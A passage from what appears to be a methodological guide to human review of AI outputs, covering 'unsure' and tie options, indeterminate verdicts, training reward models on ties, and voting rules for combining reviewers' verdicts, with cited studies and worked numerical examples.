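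A later study, *Millionaire* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018), had less encouraging results on the number of labels. It compared ordinary answering, skipping under the multiplying rule, and its own method, in which unsure workers could open a hint. Hints for the bridge task included phrases such as "concrete pylons", and those for the speech task were a few keywords from automatic transcription. The table gives the share of questions that workers answered.

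| Task | Ordinary form | Skipping allowed | Hints available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising Sydney Harbour Bridge | 100% | 74% | 99% |
| Naming dog breeds | 99.7% | 58% | 99.9% |
| Transcribing speech | 58% | 30% | 75% |

When workers could skip speech clips, few of their transcriptions were wrong, because most workers transcribed several easy clips and skipped the difficult ones. The option to skip is therefore of little use to a team that needs a transcript of every clip. Even on the ordinary form, which had no skip option, some workers typed things like "I do not know" instead of a transcription.

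These shares are for individual workers, and a panel may together answer more of the questions. If five workers each answered 58% of the dog questions and skipped the rest at random, only about 1% of the questions would get no answer (0.42⁵ ≈ 0.013). People tend to skip the same hard questions, so more would go unanswered.

Hints did better than skipping on quality as well as quantity. Workers with hints gave more correct answers than workers who could skip on all three tasks, and their majority votes contained fewer errors on the two tasks where voting was possible. Han and colleagues had an interest in this result, and someone has to know the subject well enough to write a useful hint. Still, the result suggests that before a team accepts an abstention, it should ask whether a safety leaflet or a relevant quotation would let the reviewer decide.

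### When an unsure option saves money

People have a reason to guess if a team pays nothing for "unsure", but paying for it means spending money without getting a label. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (Ding and Zhou, 2016) works out when the better quality of the remaining labels makes up for this expense. In its model, each worker's chance of being right is the same for every question, the team pays the same for an "unsure" as for a label, and the majority decides.

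They start with an ideal case in which only workers whose ability is above a threshold T give labels. The number of workers needed for a reliable majority is then roughly proportional to

- 1 / (2μ − 1)² if everyone answers
- 1 / (η(2T − 1)²) if only workers above the threshold answer

where μ is the average accuracy and η is the share of workers who reach the threshold. (These are the main terms of upper bounds, without the constants.) Two invented crowds show how much depends on who is in the crowd.

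| Crowd | Everyone answers | Only those at 80% or above answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four in five workers guess and the fifth is right 80% of the time (μ = 0.56) | 69 | 14 |
| Workers are right 70% of the time on average, and one in ten reaches 80% | 6 | 28 |

The unsure option removes many guesses in the first crowd and cuts the cost to about a fifth. In the second crowd, it removes the answers of nine out of ten workers, who were nearly as good as the tenth, and the cost more than quadruples.

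The option to abstain saves money only if workers' abilities vary widely and the threshold is above the average. In practice, people act on their confidence rather than their true ability, so Ding and Zhou also require that more able workers be more confident. If they aren't, the option loses good workers along with bad ones. Ding and Zhou also suggest first asking each worker one or a few questions with known answers and dropping anyone who gets any wrong.

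A panel that mixes students, doctors and members of the public may resemble the first crowd, while a panel of pharmacists with the same training is more like the second. This comparison is only a rough guide, because Ding and Zhou tested their conditions on simulated workers, each equally good at every question. Their model therefore excludes a reviewer who knows about diet but not about drugs, for whom abstention would probably be more useful than the model implies.

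### Volunteers who didn't know

A citizen-science project gives some support for allowing "I don't know" answers. In *Producing knowledge by admitting ignorance*, Torre, Nakayama and colleagues (2019) showed 94 volunteers 31 photographs of the Gowanus Canal, a polluted waterway in New York. Volunteers had five seconds to decide whether a marked object was a threat to the environment. They chose "I don't know" in 10.6% of cases and ran out of time in another 13.6%.

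Torre and colleagues then used these answers in a simulation, which added votes to each photo until it had at least three definite ones and the disagreement between voters fell below a chosen limit. They measured disagreement with the score that He and colleagues used for AI models' labels, except that 1 meant an even split between all the possible answers. The majority of the definite votes then determined the label.

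The researchers handled "I don't know" in three ways. They ignored it, counted it as a third answer when measuring disagreement, or replaced it with a coin toss to imitate forced choice. Coin tosses gave almost the same accuracy as ignoring "I don't know", so removing guesses did not by itself improve accuracy. Accuracy improved only when "I don't know" counted towards disagreement and the limit on disagreement was strict (below 0.5).

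Counting abstentions could help identify difficult photos. Suppose three volunteers vote "threat" and three say they don't know. If the procedure ignores the abstentions, the vote looks unanimous and review of the photo ends. If it counts them, disagreement is 0.63, and under a strict limit the photo goes to more volunteers.

When the limit on disagreement was loose, counting "I don't know" as an answer made the labels less accurate. Torre and colleagues think the procedure treated a large number of "I don't know" answers as agreement. A change of scale may also have contributed. A two-to-one vote has a disagreement score of 0.92 when there are two possible answers but only 0.58 when there are three, because the score is measured relative to a higher maximum. With the limit at 0.8, a photo with that vote would need more votes if there were two possible answers but would be finished if there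 were three, even if nobody had said "I don't know".

The gain under strict limits also came with fewer finished photos. Every volunteer had the option to abstain, so the study didn't compare them with people who lacked it. Torre and colleagues accept that people without the option might have tried harder. Those people might also not have guessed evenly. When volunteers gave a definite answer, they said "threat" 61% of the time, although only 35% of the photos showed one. When they said they didn't know, the object was a threat in only 15% of cases. Forcing people to choose might therefore have produced many false alarms about harmless objects, which a coin toss doesn't reproduce.

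### "Don't know" in surveys

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to let respondents abstain. Some think the option spares people from inventing opinions, while others think it encourages satisficing, which means giving the first acceptable response to avoid the effort of finding a better one.

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys and found support mainly for the second view. People with less education and those who put little effort into the survey were the most likely to choose "no opinion". People also chose it more often when they answered in secret instead of aloud, and on questions later in the survey. Leaving the option out didn't make the answers worse, as measured by their consistency over time and whether they changed in response to a change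 in the question.

Reviewers usually work alone at a screen, and they give less attention to the fortieth output in a batch than to the fourth. If a team shuffles the outputs and abstentions still become more common towards the end of each batch, the likely cause is tiredness rather than harder outputs.

In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) revisited the question with a preregistered experiment, with its hypotheses and design recorded in advance. They asked 4,810 Americans online whether they supported or opposed policies on eight issues, including abortion, the minimum wage and the estate tax. In half the design, the only difference was that a randomly chosen group saw "don't know" among the answers. Everyone could skip questions.

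More people declined to give an opinion when they were offered a "no opinion" option, especially those who knew less about politics. Yet offering it changed the estimated level of support on only some issues, generally by one to three percentage points. It had a larger effect on differences between groups on less familiar issues, where leaving the option out could make two groups appear to disagree more than they did.

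If some people guess, we would expect the total to change only slightly. Suppose 80 of 100 people have an opinion on a policy and 60% of them support it. If the other 20 split evenly when they have to choose, measured support is 48 + 10 = 58%, only two points lower, even though a fifth of the answers are guesses. A stable overall acceptance rate therefore does not prove that a reviewing team's individual verdicts are sound.

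People who could answer "don't know" were also more confident in the opinions they gave. That doesn't show that the option improved anyone's thinking, because the least confident people could choose it and not have their confidence measured. One respondent who first answered "don't know" on the estate tax complained about then having to choose, and asked Elkjær and Wlezien to treat the second answer as "forced and therefore invalid".

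These experiments concern attitudes, but many reviewing questions are about facts. When someone is asked whether they support the estate tax, a hesitant answer may still reflect a real leaning, which a "don't know" can hide. But a reviewer who has no idea whether an answer gives the right dose of ibuprofen adds only noise by guessing. Elkjær and Wlezien cite work by Luskin and Bullock, who found that people who answered "don't know" to factual survey questions mostly didn't know.

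The survey findings are therefore a better argument against letting reviewers abstain when they say which of two answers they prefer than when they check a claim. Questions about tone or politeness fall somewhere in between. On questions about attitudes, "don't know" can also hide an unwelcome opinion. Elkjær and Wlezien cite research by Berinsky in which answering "don't know" let people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers about racial integration. A reviewer might similarly abstain to avoid rejecting a colleague's work.

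### Models that had to choose

Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026), in *NepPlural*, directly compared forced choice with an opt-out, but with AI models as the annotators. They collected YouTube comments about young people leaving Nepal to work or study. Three native speakers independently labelled 300 comments with the writer's stance on migration, main reason, values and mood. The speakers could also mark a comment "No-Persona" if it took no position on migration. In their final labels, 116 comments (39%) were marked this way.

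GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the same comments twice. The first time they had to assign all four labels to every comment, and the second time they could answer "No-Persona". In the table, F1 is the average over the four kinds of label, and false abstentions are "No-Persona" answers to comments that have a position, as a share of the 184 such comments.

| Model | F1 on all comments, forced | F1 on all comments, with opt-out | False abstentions |
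|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.75 | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 8.2% |

Much of the improvement was inevitable, because under forced choice the models couldn't be right about any of the 116 comments without a position. When allowed to abstain, GPT-5.2 did so wrongly on about 29 comments, Claude on about 15 and Gemini on about 9. On cases where two native speakers had agreed on a position, F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.79 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.83 to 0.78 for Claude, and stayed at 0.86 for Gemini, although Nyachhyon and colleagues write that the gain didn't come at the expense of the other labels.

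Even when they could abstain, the models sometimes assigned a position to text that didn't express one. All three classified a question about how much one can really save abroad as support for migration.

The models agreed more when they had to choose (Fleiss' kappa 0.72) than when they could opt out (0.65), but their labels were less accurate. A team that checked only agreement would therefore have chosen to force a choice.

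"No-Persona" is closer to "does not apply" than to "I can't tell", and annotators had no option for a comment that took a position but was too unclear to label. The experiment is good evidence that annotators need a way to record that a question doesn't apply, but it provides little evidence about how people behave when they are unsure.

### Testing abstention on a real panel

None of these experiments randomly gave some reviewers of AI outputs the option to abstain and withheld it from others. A team with enough reviewers could run such an experiment, giving both groups the same outputs, criteria and pay. It should compare the final labels on all the outputs, after an adjudicator has dealt with the abstentions, because comparing only the verdicts that reviewers chose to give would favour the group that could abstain. It should also count the cost of the adjudication.

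A smaller team can learn something from a single group of reviewers. For a random tenth of abstentions due to lack of expertise or evidence, it can ask the reviewer which verdict they would have given if they had to choose, and store the answer separately. An adjudicator then decides those outputs without seeing the reviewer's answer. If the withheld verdicts are right about half the time on a sample split evenly between acceptable and unacceptable outputs, reviewers are abstaining where they would only have guessed. If they are right nearly as often as ordinary verdicts, reviewers are being too cautious or saving themselves effort, and the team is paying adjudicators for work the first reviewers could have done.

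## Outputs for which more than one verdict is defensible

Reviewers can be torn between verdicts on an output even when they have all the knowledge and evidence they need. Suppose the user had named the blood pressure tablets, and the chatbot had added "check with a pharmacist first if you have kidney problems". The criterion requires answers to warn of serious risks. A pharmacist may think it reasonable either to accept the answer because it mentions the kidneys or to reject it because it doesn't say that the combination can harm healthy kidneys.

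This is different from abstaining for lack of knowledge or evidence. A team can tell the two apart by asking the reviewer what she would need to find out before deciding. A reviewer who lacks information can usually name it, such as which tablets the user takes. The pharmacist has nothing left to look up, and could only ask the owner of the criteria what counts as a warning.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such cases indeterminate. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, gives two causes. A task can be ambiguous, with too little context to show what a speaker meant, or it can rest on a vague concept, such as "stereotype". The owner of the criteria can settle the kidney question with one sentence, but it is much harder to write a rule that settles every question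 about whether an answer is helpful or offensive.

### What a forced choice conceals

Under forced choice, the pharmacist has to pick accept or reject. The alternative is to ask for her response set, every verdict she considers defensible. The table shows two groups of 100 reviewers judging the same answer, assuming that reviewers who find both verdicts defensible pick each half the time.

| | Group A | Group B |
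|---|---|---|
| Only acceptance is defensible | 60 | 20 |
| Only rejection is defensible | 40 | 0 |
| Both are defensible | 0 | 80 |
| Accept when forced to choose | 60 | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| Reject when forced to choose | 40 | 0 + 40 = 40 |

The forced-choice results are identical, but the groups hold very different views. In Group A, 40 people think it would be wrong to accept the answer, while nobody in Group B thinks so. A team that sees only a 60–40 split can't tell whether its reviewers seriously disagree or whether many of them would be content with either verdict.

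Guerdan and colleagues describe the path from views to recorded answers as

o = F E θ

Here θ lists the share of reviewers who would hold each response set after careful thought. E describes how slips change those sets, F describes how reviewers pick one answer from the set they end up with, and o lists the resulting share of reviewers who give each forced-choice answer.

Suppose a tenth of the 80 people in Group B who would defend either verdict overlook the sentence about kidneys and conclude that only rejection is defensible. This effect of E leaves 72 people who would defend either verdict and 8 who would defend only rejection. F then splits the 72 evenly, so the group accepts 20 + 36 = 56 times instead of 60.

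The team can't infer θ from o here, even if no reviewer makes a mistake. The share who accept is a + fb, where a is the share who would only accept, b is the share who would defend either verdict, and f is how often that second group accepts. The team observes only the total, which depends on three unknowns. Recruiting more reviewers makes the 60% more precise but doesn't help distinguish Group A from Group B.

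In the model, slips and picking habits are the same for all reviewers of an output. This is a simplification, since a cautious pharmacist and a relaxed one may well pick differently.

### Choosing the wrong automated judge

Picking habits matter most when a team compares people with an automated judge. Suppose three quarters of Group B's undecided people pick rejection because it feels safer. The group now gives 40 acceptances and 60 rejections, so the majority label is "reject". A judge whose ratings of what is defensible match Group B's, but which usually picks acceptance when both verdicts are defensible, is marked wrong on this output. A judge that rates only rejection as defensible is marked right, although 20 of the reviewers would call rejection indefensible and all 100 would defend acceptance.

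Teams commonly score judges by how often they match the majority label, which Guerdan and colleagues call the hit rate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report that people who validate judges still rely on exact matches. They object that this measure ignores chance agreement, which is a separate problem from outputs having more than one defensible verdict.

In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that hit rates were unreliable when outputs had two defensible answers and people tended to favor one while judges tended to favor the other. Reviewers' mistakes affected the choice of judge less, even when simulated reviewers made them 30% of the time, because every judge was scored against the same faulty labels. However, these mistakes did distort estimates of how common a fault was.

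The researchers then compared five AI models as judges of toxic language, using comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset, in place of chatbot outputs. The people who labelled the comments had to pick a single answer for each, so their response sets were unknown. Guerdan and colleagues therefore tried several assumptions about how many of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have found "toxic" reasonable. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the people would have found that label reasonable, and checked how often each judge led to the same decision.

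| Assumed share who would also defend "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 matches people | Mistral Small matches people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Selecting by hit rate led to Sonnet every time, because the hit rate depends only on the forced answers. If the true share were 30%, a team that selected this way would get a judge that matched people on 55% of decisions when another matched them on 84%, a relative drop of 34.5%.

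Raising the assumed share can only change a comment's label from "not toxic" to "toxic". If Mistral Small's answers stayed the same while its agreement rose from 6% to 100%, it must have labelled at least 94% of the comments toxic. It ranked best because the assumption had changed most of the comments' labels to "toxic", and few teams would want a filter that blocks nearly everything.

The evidence for assuming 30% is also weak. Guerdan and colleagues note that the two models closest to the human ratings gave figures of 32% and 44% when they supplied both kinds of answer themselves. The other three gave between 4% and 11%, a range in which Sonnet was the better choice. Some of the people who answered "hard to say" may simply not have known.

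Measures based on response sets can fail too. One of them, the average squared difference between the rates at which people and the judge endorse each label, selected Mistral Small at 0%, 10% and 20%, even though Mistral Small did much worse than Sonnet at all three.

The later conference version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), tested the idea more widely, on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges selected with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. That is the largest loss reported, so a team shouldn't expect it on a typical task, but the results show that the problem is not limited to one dataset.

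Guerdan and colleagues also say that forced choice underestimates how common toxicity is. When they raised the assumed share from 0% to 5%, the number of toxic comments doubled. But the two methods may measure different things. In Group B, 40% of reviewers reject under forced choice and 80% consider rejection defensible, while 60% accept and 100% consider acceptance defensible. Because response sets raise the figures for both verdicts, a team has to decide in advance which figure to base its decision on. A hospital might withhold an answer if a fifth of reviewers would defend rejecting it. A company comparing automated judges might count either verdict as correct.

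### Ties between two outputs

Reviewers often compare two outputs and say which is better. The equivalent question in these comparisons is whether reviewers may call a tie. If ties aren't allowed, a 50–50 vote could mean that nobody sees a difference, or that half the voters strongly prefer each output.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two models. Ties were concentrated among closely matched models. Lee left them out of the main analysis and estimated the number of remaining votes needed to detect a real difference as

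n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

where δ is the winner's share of the votes minus one half. This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 such votes, six had a winner with no more than 60%. In the middle of that group, the winner had about 57%, and a reliable result would take roughly 500 votes.

Suppose 1,000 people compare two models, and 448 prefer the first, 352 prefer the second and 200 call a tie. There are three ways to treat the ties.

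| Treatment of ties | First model's share | People needed, including those who tie |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 56% of 800 | about 910 |
| Give each model half a win | 54.8% of 1,000 | about 910 |
| Make those voters choose, and they choose at random | 54.8% of 1,000, on average | about 1,140 |

Counting a tie as half a win for each side brings the result closer to even but also makes the votes less variable, so the team needs the same number of people as when it leaves ties out. Forbidding ties, so that people who see no difference choose at random, also brings the result closer to even but adds noise, so the team in this example needs about 25% more people. Lee found that other ways of coding ties shrank the measured differences and raised the number of votes needed, but didn't change the overall conclusions.

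Leaving ties out has a different drawback, because it hides how common they were. A 56% win rate for the first model could describe a pair with 5% ties, where it leads by 11.4 votes per 100 people, or one with 60% ties, where it leads by 4.8. Someone deciding whether to pay more for the first model should know the share of ties.

### Where a tie begins

A tie option works well only if reviewers use it in the same way. Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, tested this with search results rather than AI outputs. Online workers judged which web page in each of 792 pairs was more relevant to a search query. In one version of the task they had to choose a page, and in the other they could say that the two were equivalent. At least three workers judged each pair in each version.

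Fleiss' kappa was 0.498 without the tie option and 0.253 with it. To find the source of the disagreement, Hui and Berberich merged the two "better" answers, leaving only "tied" and "not tied". Kappa fell to 0.073, so workers agreed on whether a pair was tied little more than chance would predict. The prevalence paradox can't explain the low kappa, because ties made up 39% of the answers.

Ties were also often inconsistent: page A could tie with B, and B with C, without A tying with C. Among groups of three pages with at least two ties, the answers were consistent only 32% of the time, compared with 96% for all groups when workers had to choose one page over the other. A team that saves money by inferring some comparisons from others can't safely do so with ties.

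But the tie option prevented errors. Trained judges had already graded the pages, and the next table covers the pairs in which they had given the two pages different grades.

| Workers' combined answer | Had to choose | Could call a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the trained judges | 81% | 62% |
| Tie | – | 31% |
| Preferred the other page | 19% | 7% |

With a tie option, workers contradicted the trained judges much less often, and about 90% of their remaining choices were right. But they also gave up some correct answers. Assuming the tie option did not change their other choices, workers who had to choose were right on a little over 60% of the pairs that would otherwise have been ties, somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing.

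Hui and Berberich conclude that forced choice gives better judgements than allowing ties, with a kappa of 0.530 against the trained judges, compared with 0.419. This result depends on how they treated 216 pairs that the trained judges had graded equally. They assumed that half of the forced choices on these pairs were correct, although the grades gave no reason to prefer either page. When they counted all of those choices as wrong, the kappa for forced choice was 0.358, below that of the version with ties. Neither calculation is quite fair. The total time workers took did not differ significantly, so the choice between the two forms rests on quality.

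### Training on ties that reviewers had to break

Developers use comparisons to train models, often by way of a reward model, which learns to give better scores to the answers people prefer. The usual method assumes that people prefer the first answer with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. This formula has no place for a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, proposed using a version from 1967 that does, in which the probability of preferring the first answer is

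1 / (1 + θe⁻ᵈ)

and θ controls how readily people call a tie. With θ at 1 there are no ties, and with θ at 3 people call a tie on half of all equally good pairs.

Suppose θ is 3 and the first answer is better by d = 1. Then 47.5% of people prefer the first answer, 11% prefer the second and 41.5% see a tie. If everyone has to choose and those who see a tie pick at random, the vote is about 68% to 32%. The usual formula turns this into a difference of 0.77 instead of 1, so the model learns to underestimate how much better people think the first answer is.

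The answers stay in the same order, but the differences between their scores shrink unevenly. With the same θ, a tiny difference shrinks by about a quarter and a difference of 4 by about an eighth, so a developer can't correct the scores by multiplying them all by the same number.

This result depends on people breaking ties at random. If they picked the better answer in 62% of ties, roughly as the workers in the search experiment seem to have done, the vote would be 73% to 27% and the inferred difference would be 1.0, with no shrinkage. Search pages differ from chatbot answers, and the exact cancellation is partly luck, but a developer should measure how reviewers break ties before correcting for the shrinkage.

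Liu and colleagues tried a correction on a public set of human preferences that contains no ties. It raised a small model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 53% to 60%. When they trained a larger model with the correction, two AI judges preferred its answers to those of an uncorrected model in 56% and 54% of the comparisons in which they chose a winner. To get labelled ties for a further test, they asked two AI models to search more than 160,000 pairs. One model found 847 ties and the other 3,553, so models too differ in what they label a tie.

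Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, studied a method that trains a language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. They added pairs whose answers were nearly equal in quality to the training data and marked the slightly better answer as the winner. The resulting models were worse at translation and summarisation than those trained only on clear preferences. Recording a tie as a win pushes the model to favour one answer even though the two are about equally good.

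They then changed the training formula so that a pair marked as a tie pulls the two scores together. With this change, adding ties no longer made the models worse and kept them closer to the model they started from. The ties came from automatic scores rather than people, so the experiment didn't test what happens when reviewers disagree about them.

Many developers discard close pairs. Chen and colleagues cite the makers of Llama 3, who train only on answers that reviewers considered better or significantly better. This avoids the damage from training on close pairs but wastes paid judgements. It is still a reasonable default, since the main benefit of keeping ties in these experiments was a model that changed less, which not every developer wants.

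### Which form to use

| Form | What the team learns | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which answer each reviewer picks | The team can't tell a firm verdict from an arbitrary pick, and may choose the wrong automated judge |
| Response set | Which verdicts each reviewer would defend | Reviewers must consider each verdict separately, and the team must decide how many defenders are enough |
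| Tie option, for comparisons | Whether each reviewer sees a difference that matters | Fewer clear preferences, and disagreement about what counts as a tie |

Forced choice is good enough when the criteria settle nearly every case, or when the team only needs to know which of two systems does better overall. Otherwise, an accept-or-reject form needs only one extra button to record that both verdicts are defensible. "Either verdict is defensible" is a clearer label than "Maybe", which Guerdan and colleagues suggest, because reviewers who don't know the answer would also press "Maybe". The form should keep this button separate from the one for abstaining.

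In their simulations, one rating per output with such a third option worked as well for selecting automated judges as three ratings without it. Real reviewers will probably save a team fewer ratings, because the simulated reviewers always used the option when it applied, whereas the workers comparing web pages didn't agree on when to call a tie. The criteria should therefore include examples of outputs that do and don't qualify for the option, and the trial batch should show whether reviewers can apply them.

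A team that already has a large set of forced-choice labels can keep the old question and also ask reviewers, "Would the opposite verdict also be reasonable?" Answers to the old question remain comparable with the existing labels, and answers to the new one show how many of the verdicts were close to arbitrary. Asking the new question on a random tenth of outputs would be enough to learn whether such verdicts are common.

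## Combining the verdicts into a decision

The team needs a rule that turns the reviewers' verdicts into one final label. In the ibuprofen case, one reviewer accepted the answer, one rejected it and one abstained. Depending on the rule, the team could reject the answer, record a tie or call in a fourth reviewer. The team should choose its rule before it sees any verdicts, because otherwise it can pick whichever rule gives the result it hoped for.

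### What each voting rule gets wrong

Four rules are common when every reviewer either accepts or rejects:

- Majority: the verdict that more than half the panel gives becomes the final label.
- Supermajority: a larger share, such as four reviewers out of five, must agree, or the output stays unresolved.
- Unanimity: everyone must agree, or the output stays unresolved.
- Single veto: one rejection is enough to reject, so the panel accepts only what everybody accepts.

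Suppose three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of outputs and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so a majority is right 89.6% of the time. All three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8% of outputs. If the panel decides only when all three agree, it decides 52% of outputs, and 0.8/52, or 1.5%, of those decisions are wrong.

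The table applies the rules to 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are acceptable. Each reviewer is right 80% of the time on both acceptable and unacceptable outputs.

| Rule | False acceptances | False rejections | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 21 | 83 | 0 |
| Unanimity of three | 2 | 6 | 480 |
| Single veto, three reviewers | 2 | 390 | 0 |
| Majority of five | 12 | 46 | 0 |
| Supermajority, four of five | 1 | 5 | 256 |

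Unanimity and the single veto let through the same two bad outputs, because under both rules the panel accepts an output only when all three reviewers do. The reviewers disagree on 480 outputs. Unanimity leaves these for someone else to decide, while the veto rejects them all, including 384 that were acceptable. A veto also rejects more outputs as the panel grows, and with five reviewers it would reject 538 of the 800 acceptable ones.

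The supermajority rule with five reviewers makes about as few errors as the unanimity rule with three and leaves roughly half as many outputs unresolved. But it takes 2,000 more first-pass verdicts to avoid 224 adjudications, so it saves money only if an adjudication costs more than about nine times as much as a verdict.

Which rule is cheapest depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose an expert can settle any unresolved output correctly for $10. For the same 1,000 outputs and three reviewers, errors and expert fees come to:

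| False acceptance costs | False rejection costs | Majority | Unanimity, then the expert | Single veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $2,080 | $4,960 | $7,840 |
| $200 | $20 | $5,824 | $5,248 | $8,128 |
| $500 | $5 | $10,816 | $5,632 | $2,752 |

A majority is good enough when neither kind of error does much harm, as may be the case for a developer who only wants a rough idea of whether a new version is better. A veto suits a hospital that publishes stock answers to common questions, since a dangerous answer does great harm and somebody can rewrite a good answer that the panel rejected. Requiring unanimity and sending disagreements to an expert is best in between, where false acceptances do serious harm but the team can't throw away hundreds of good outputs.

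A team can also treat the two kinds of split vote differently. In this example, the panel accepts 326 outputs by two votes to one, and 94% of those acceptances are right. It rejects 154 outputs by two votes to one, but only half of those rejections are right, because acceptable outputs are four times as common as unacceptable ones and so give reviewers more chances to reject wrongly. An expert who rechecks these votes corrects one label for every two split rejections, but only one for every 17 split acceptances. Rechecking the acceptances is the better use of the expert's time if a false acceptance does more than about 8.5 times as much harm as a false rejection.

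### When reviewers make the same mistakes

These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that something misleads all three reviewers on the same 10% of outputs, that their mistakes on the other 90% are independent, and that each reviewer is still 80% accurate overall. Each reviewer must then be right on 0.8/0.9 = 88.9% of the remaining outputs.

| | Independent mistakes | Misled together on 10% |
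|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each reviewer | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| Outputs settled unanimously | 52% | 73% |
| Unanimous decisions that are wrong | 1.5% | 13.8% |
| Cohen's kappa between two reviewers | 0.36 | 0.64 |

(The kappas assume that half the outputs are acceptable and that mistakes fall evenly on both kinds.)

Majority accuracy falls by less than three points, but unanimous decisions are now wrong about nine times as often, and nobody looks at those outputs again. Measures of agreement don't reveal the problem, because the panel is unanimous more often and its kappa is much higher. Adding reviewers helps little if the same thing misleads them all. Five reviewers with independent mistakes would reach 94.2% accuracy by majority, but only 89.0% if they were misled together on 10% of outputs, and no number of reviewers could exceed 90%.

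Shared training leads reviewers to make the same errors when it contains a mistake, such as an outdated dosage, or leaves something out. A misleading example in the guidelines does the same, even when the reviewers have quite different backgrounds. Difficult material alone can also cause shared errors. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe a collection of texts in which annotators marked names. The annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

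When reviewers all see the same AI advice and it is wrong, they all get the same wrong suggestion. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, seeing the assistant's reasoning and verdict lowered workers' accuracy from 61.5% to about 45% on sentences the assistant had got wrong. If each worker independently had the same chance of being right on every sentence, a majority vote of three would be right 67% of the time without the advice and 43% with it. Once advice has pushed individual accuracy below 50%, a larger panel makes the result worse.

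Shared errors can make a vote less accurate. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) examines three hearing tests on 666 people, for whom a more reliable measure had established who had impaired hearing. Counting two positive tests out of three as impairment gave false alarms for 42% of the people without it and missed 30% of those with it. These rates were high mainly because the individual tests were poor. With the same individual error rates but independent errors, the figures would still have been about 40% and 24%. However, independent errors would have raised the vote's overall accuracy from about 63%, no better than the best single test, to about 67%.

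Even panelists who trained differently and give their verdicts before seeing any AI advice may share some mistakes. To check, the team can send some unanimous outputs to an outside expert who learned from a different textbook, since one who learned from the same textbook would miss the same errors. Among 50 such outputs, the expert should find about seven errors in the misled panel's decisions and probably none or one in the independent panel's.

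### Four ways to count an abstention

A panel whose members may abstain also needs a rule for handling abstentions. If the team can't remove the reason for an abstention, it can leave the abstention out of the count, count it as non-acceptance, replace the reviewer or escalate the output to an adjudicator. The table shows the result for a three-member panel that decides by majority.

| Treatment | Accept, accept, abstain | Accept, reject, abstain | Accept, abstain, abstain |
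|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the abstention | Accepted, 2 to 0 | Tied, 1 to 1 | Accepted on a single verdict |
| Treat it as non-acceptance | Accepted, 2 of 3 | Not accepted, 1 of 3 | Not accepted, 1 of 3 |
| Replace the reviewer | Accepted, whatever the replacement decides | The replacement decides | Accepted if at least one of two replacements accepts |
| Escalate the output | The adjudicator decides | The adjudicator decides | The adjudicator decides |

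Dropping abstentions takes little effort, but it lets one reviewer decide for a panel of three when the other two abstain. That reviewer may be the only one who knows the subject, or the only one who didn't notice how little evidence there was.

Treating abstentions as non-acceptance makes sense when deciding whether to release an output, because the team can withhold anything that lacks enough support. It works badly for training data and scores, because recording accept-abstain-abstain as a rejection attributes a fault to an output in which no reviewer found one. The final label should therefore be "not accepted" rather than "rejected". Under a unanimity or veto rule, counting abstentions as non-acceptance also lets any reviewer block an output without giving a verdict against it.

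Replacing a reviewer who abstained makes sense if they lacked expertise or had a conflict of interest. If they abstained because evidence is missing, calling replacements until enough people give a verdict will select the most overconfident reviewers. The team should limit replacements, perhaps to one per output, and then escalate.

Escalation is the most careful treatment and takes the most work. For accept-accept-abstain under majority voting, it adds a fresh opinion on an output that already has the two votes it needs. The extra work may be justified if a false acceptance is dangerous.

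Reviewers who say that either verdict is defensible would be content with whichever label the others choose, so the team can leave them out of the vote without ignoring an objection.

### How many verdicts are enough

Teams that drop abstentions need a minimum number of accept or reject verdicts. With a minimum of two on a panel of three, accept-accept-abstain passes, while accept-abstain-abstain goes to an adjudicator. Accept-reject-abstain meets the minimum but is tied, so it also goes to an adjudicator.

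The rule must also state whether the majority is calculated from the whole panel or only from the reviewers who didn't abstain. Suppose two of five reviewers accept an output, one rejects it and two abstain. Two thirds of those who accepted or rejected the output accepted it, but they are only two fifths of the panel. A team that excludes abstentions would accept the output and a team that counts the whole panel would not, although both could describe their rule as "majority vote, minimum three verdicts".

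The chance that the label is right can guide the choice of minimum. If reviewers are 80% accurate, make independent mistakes and see as many acceptable as unacceptable outputs, the chances are:

| Substantive verdicts | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| One | 80% |
| Two that match | 94% |
| Two against one | 80% |
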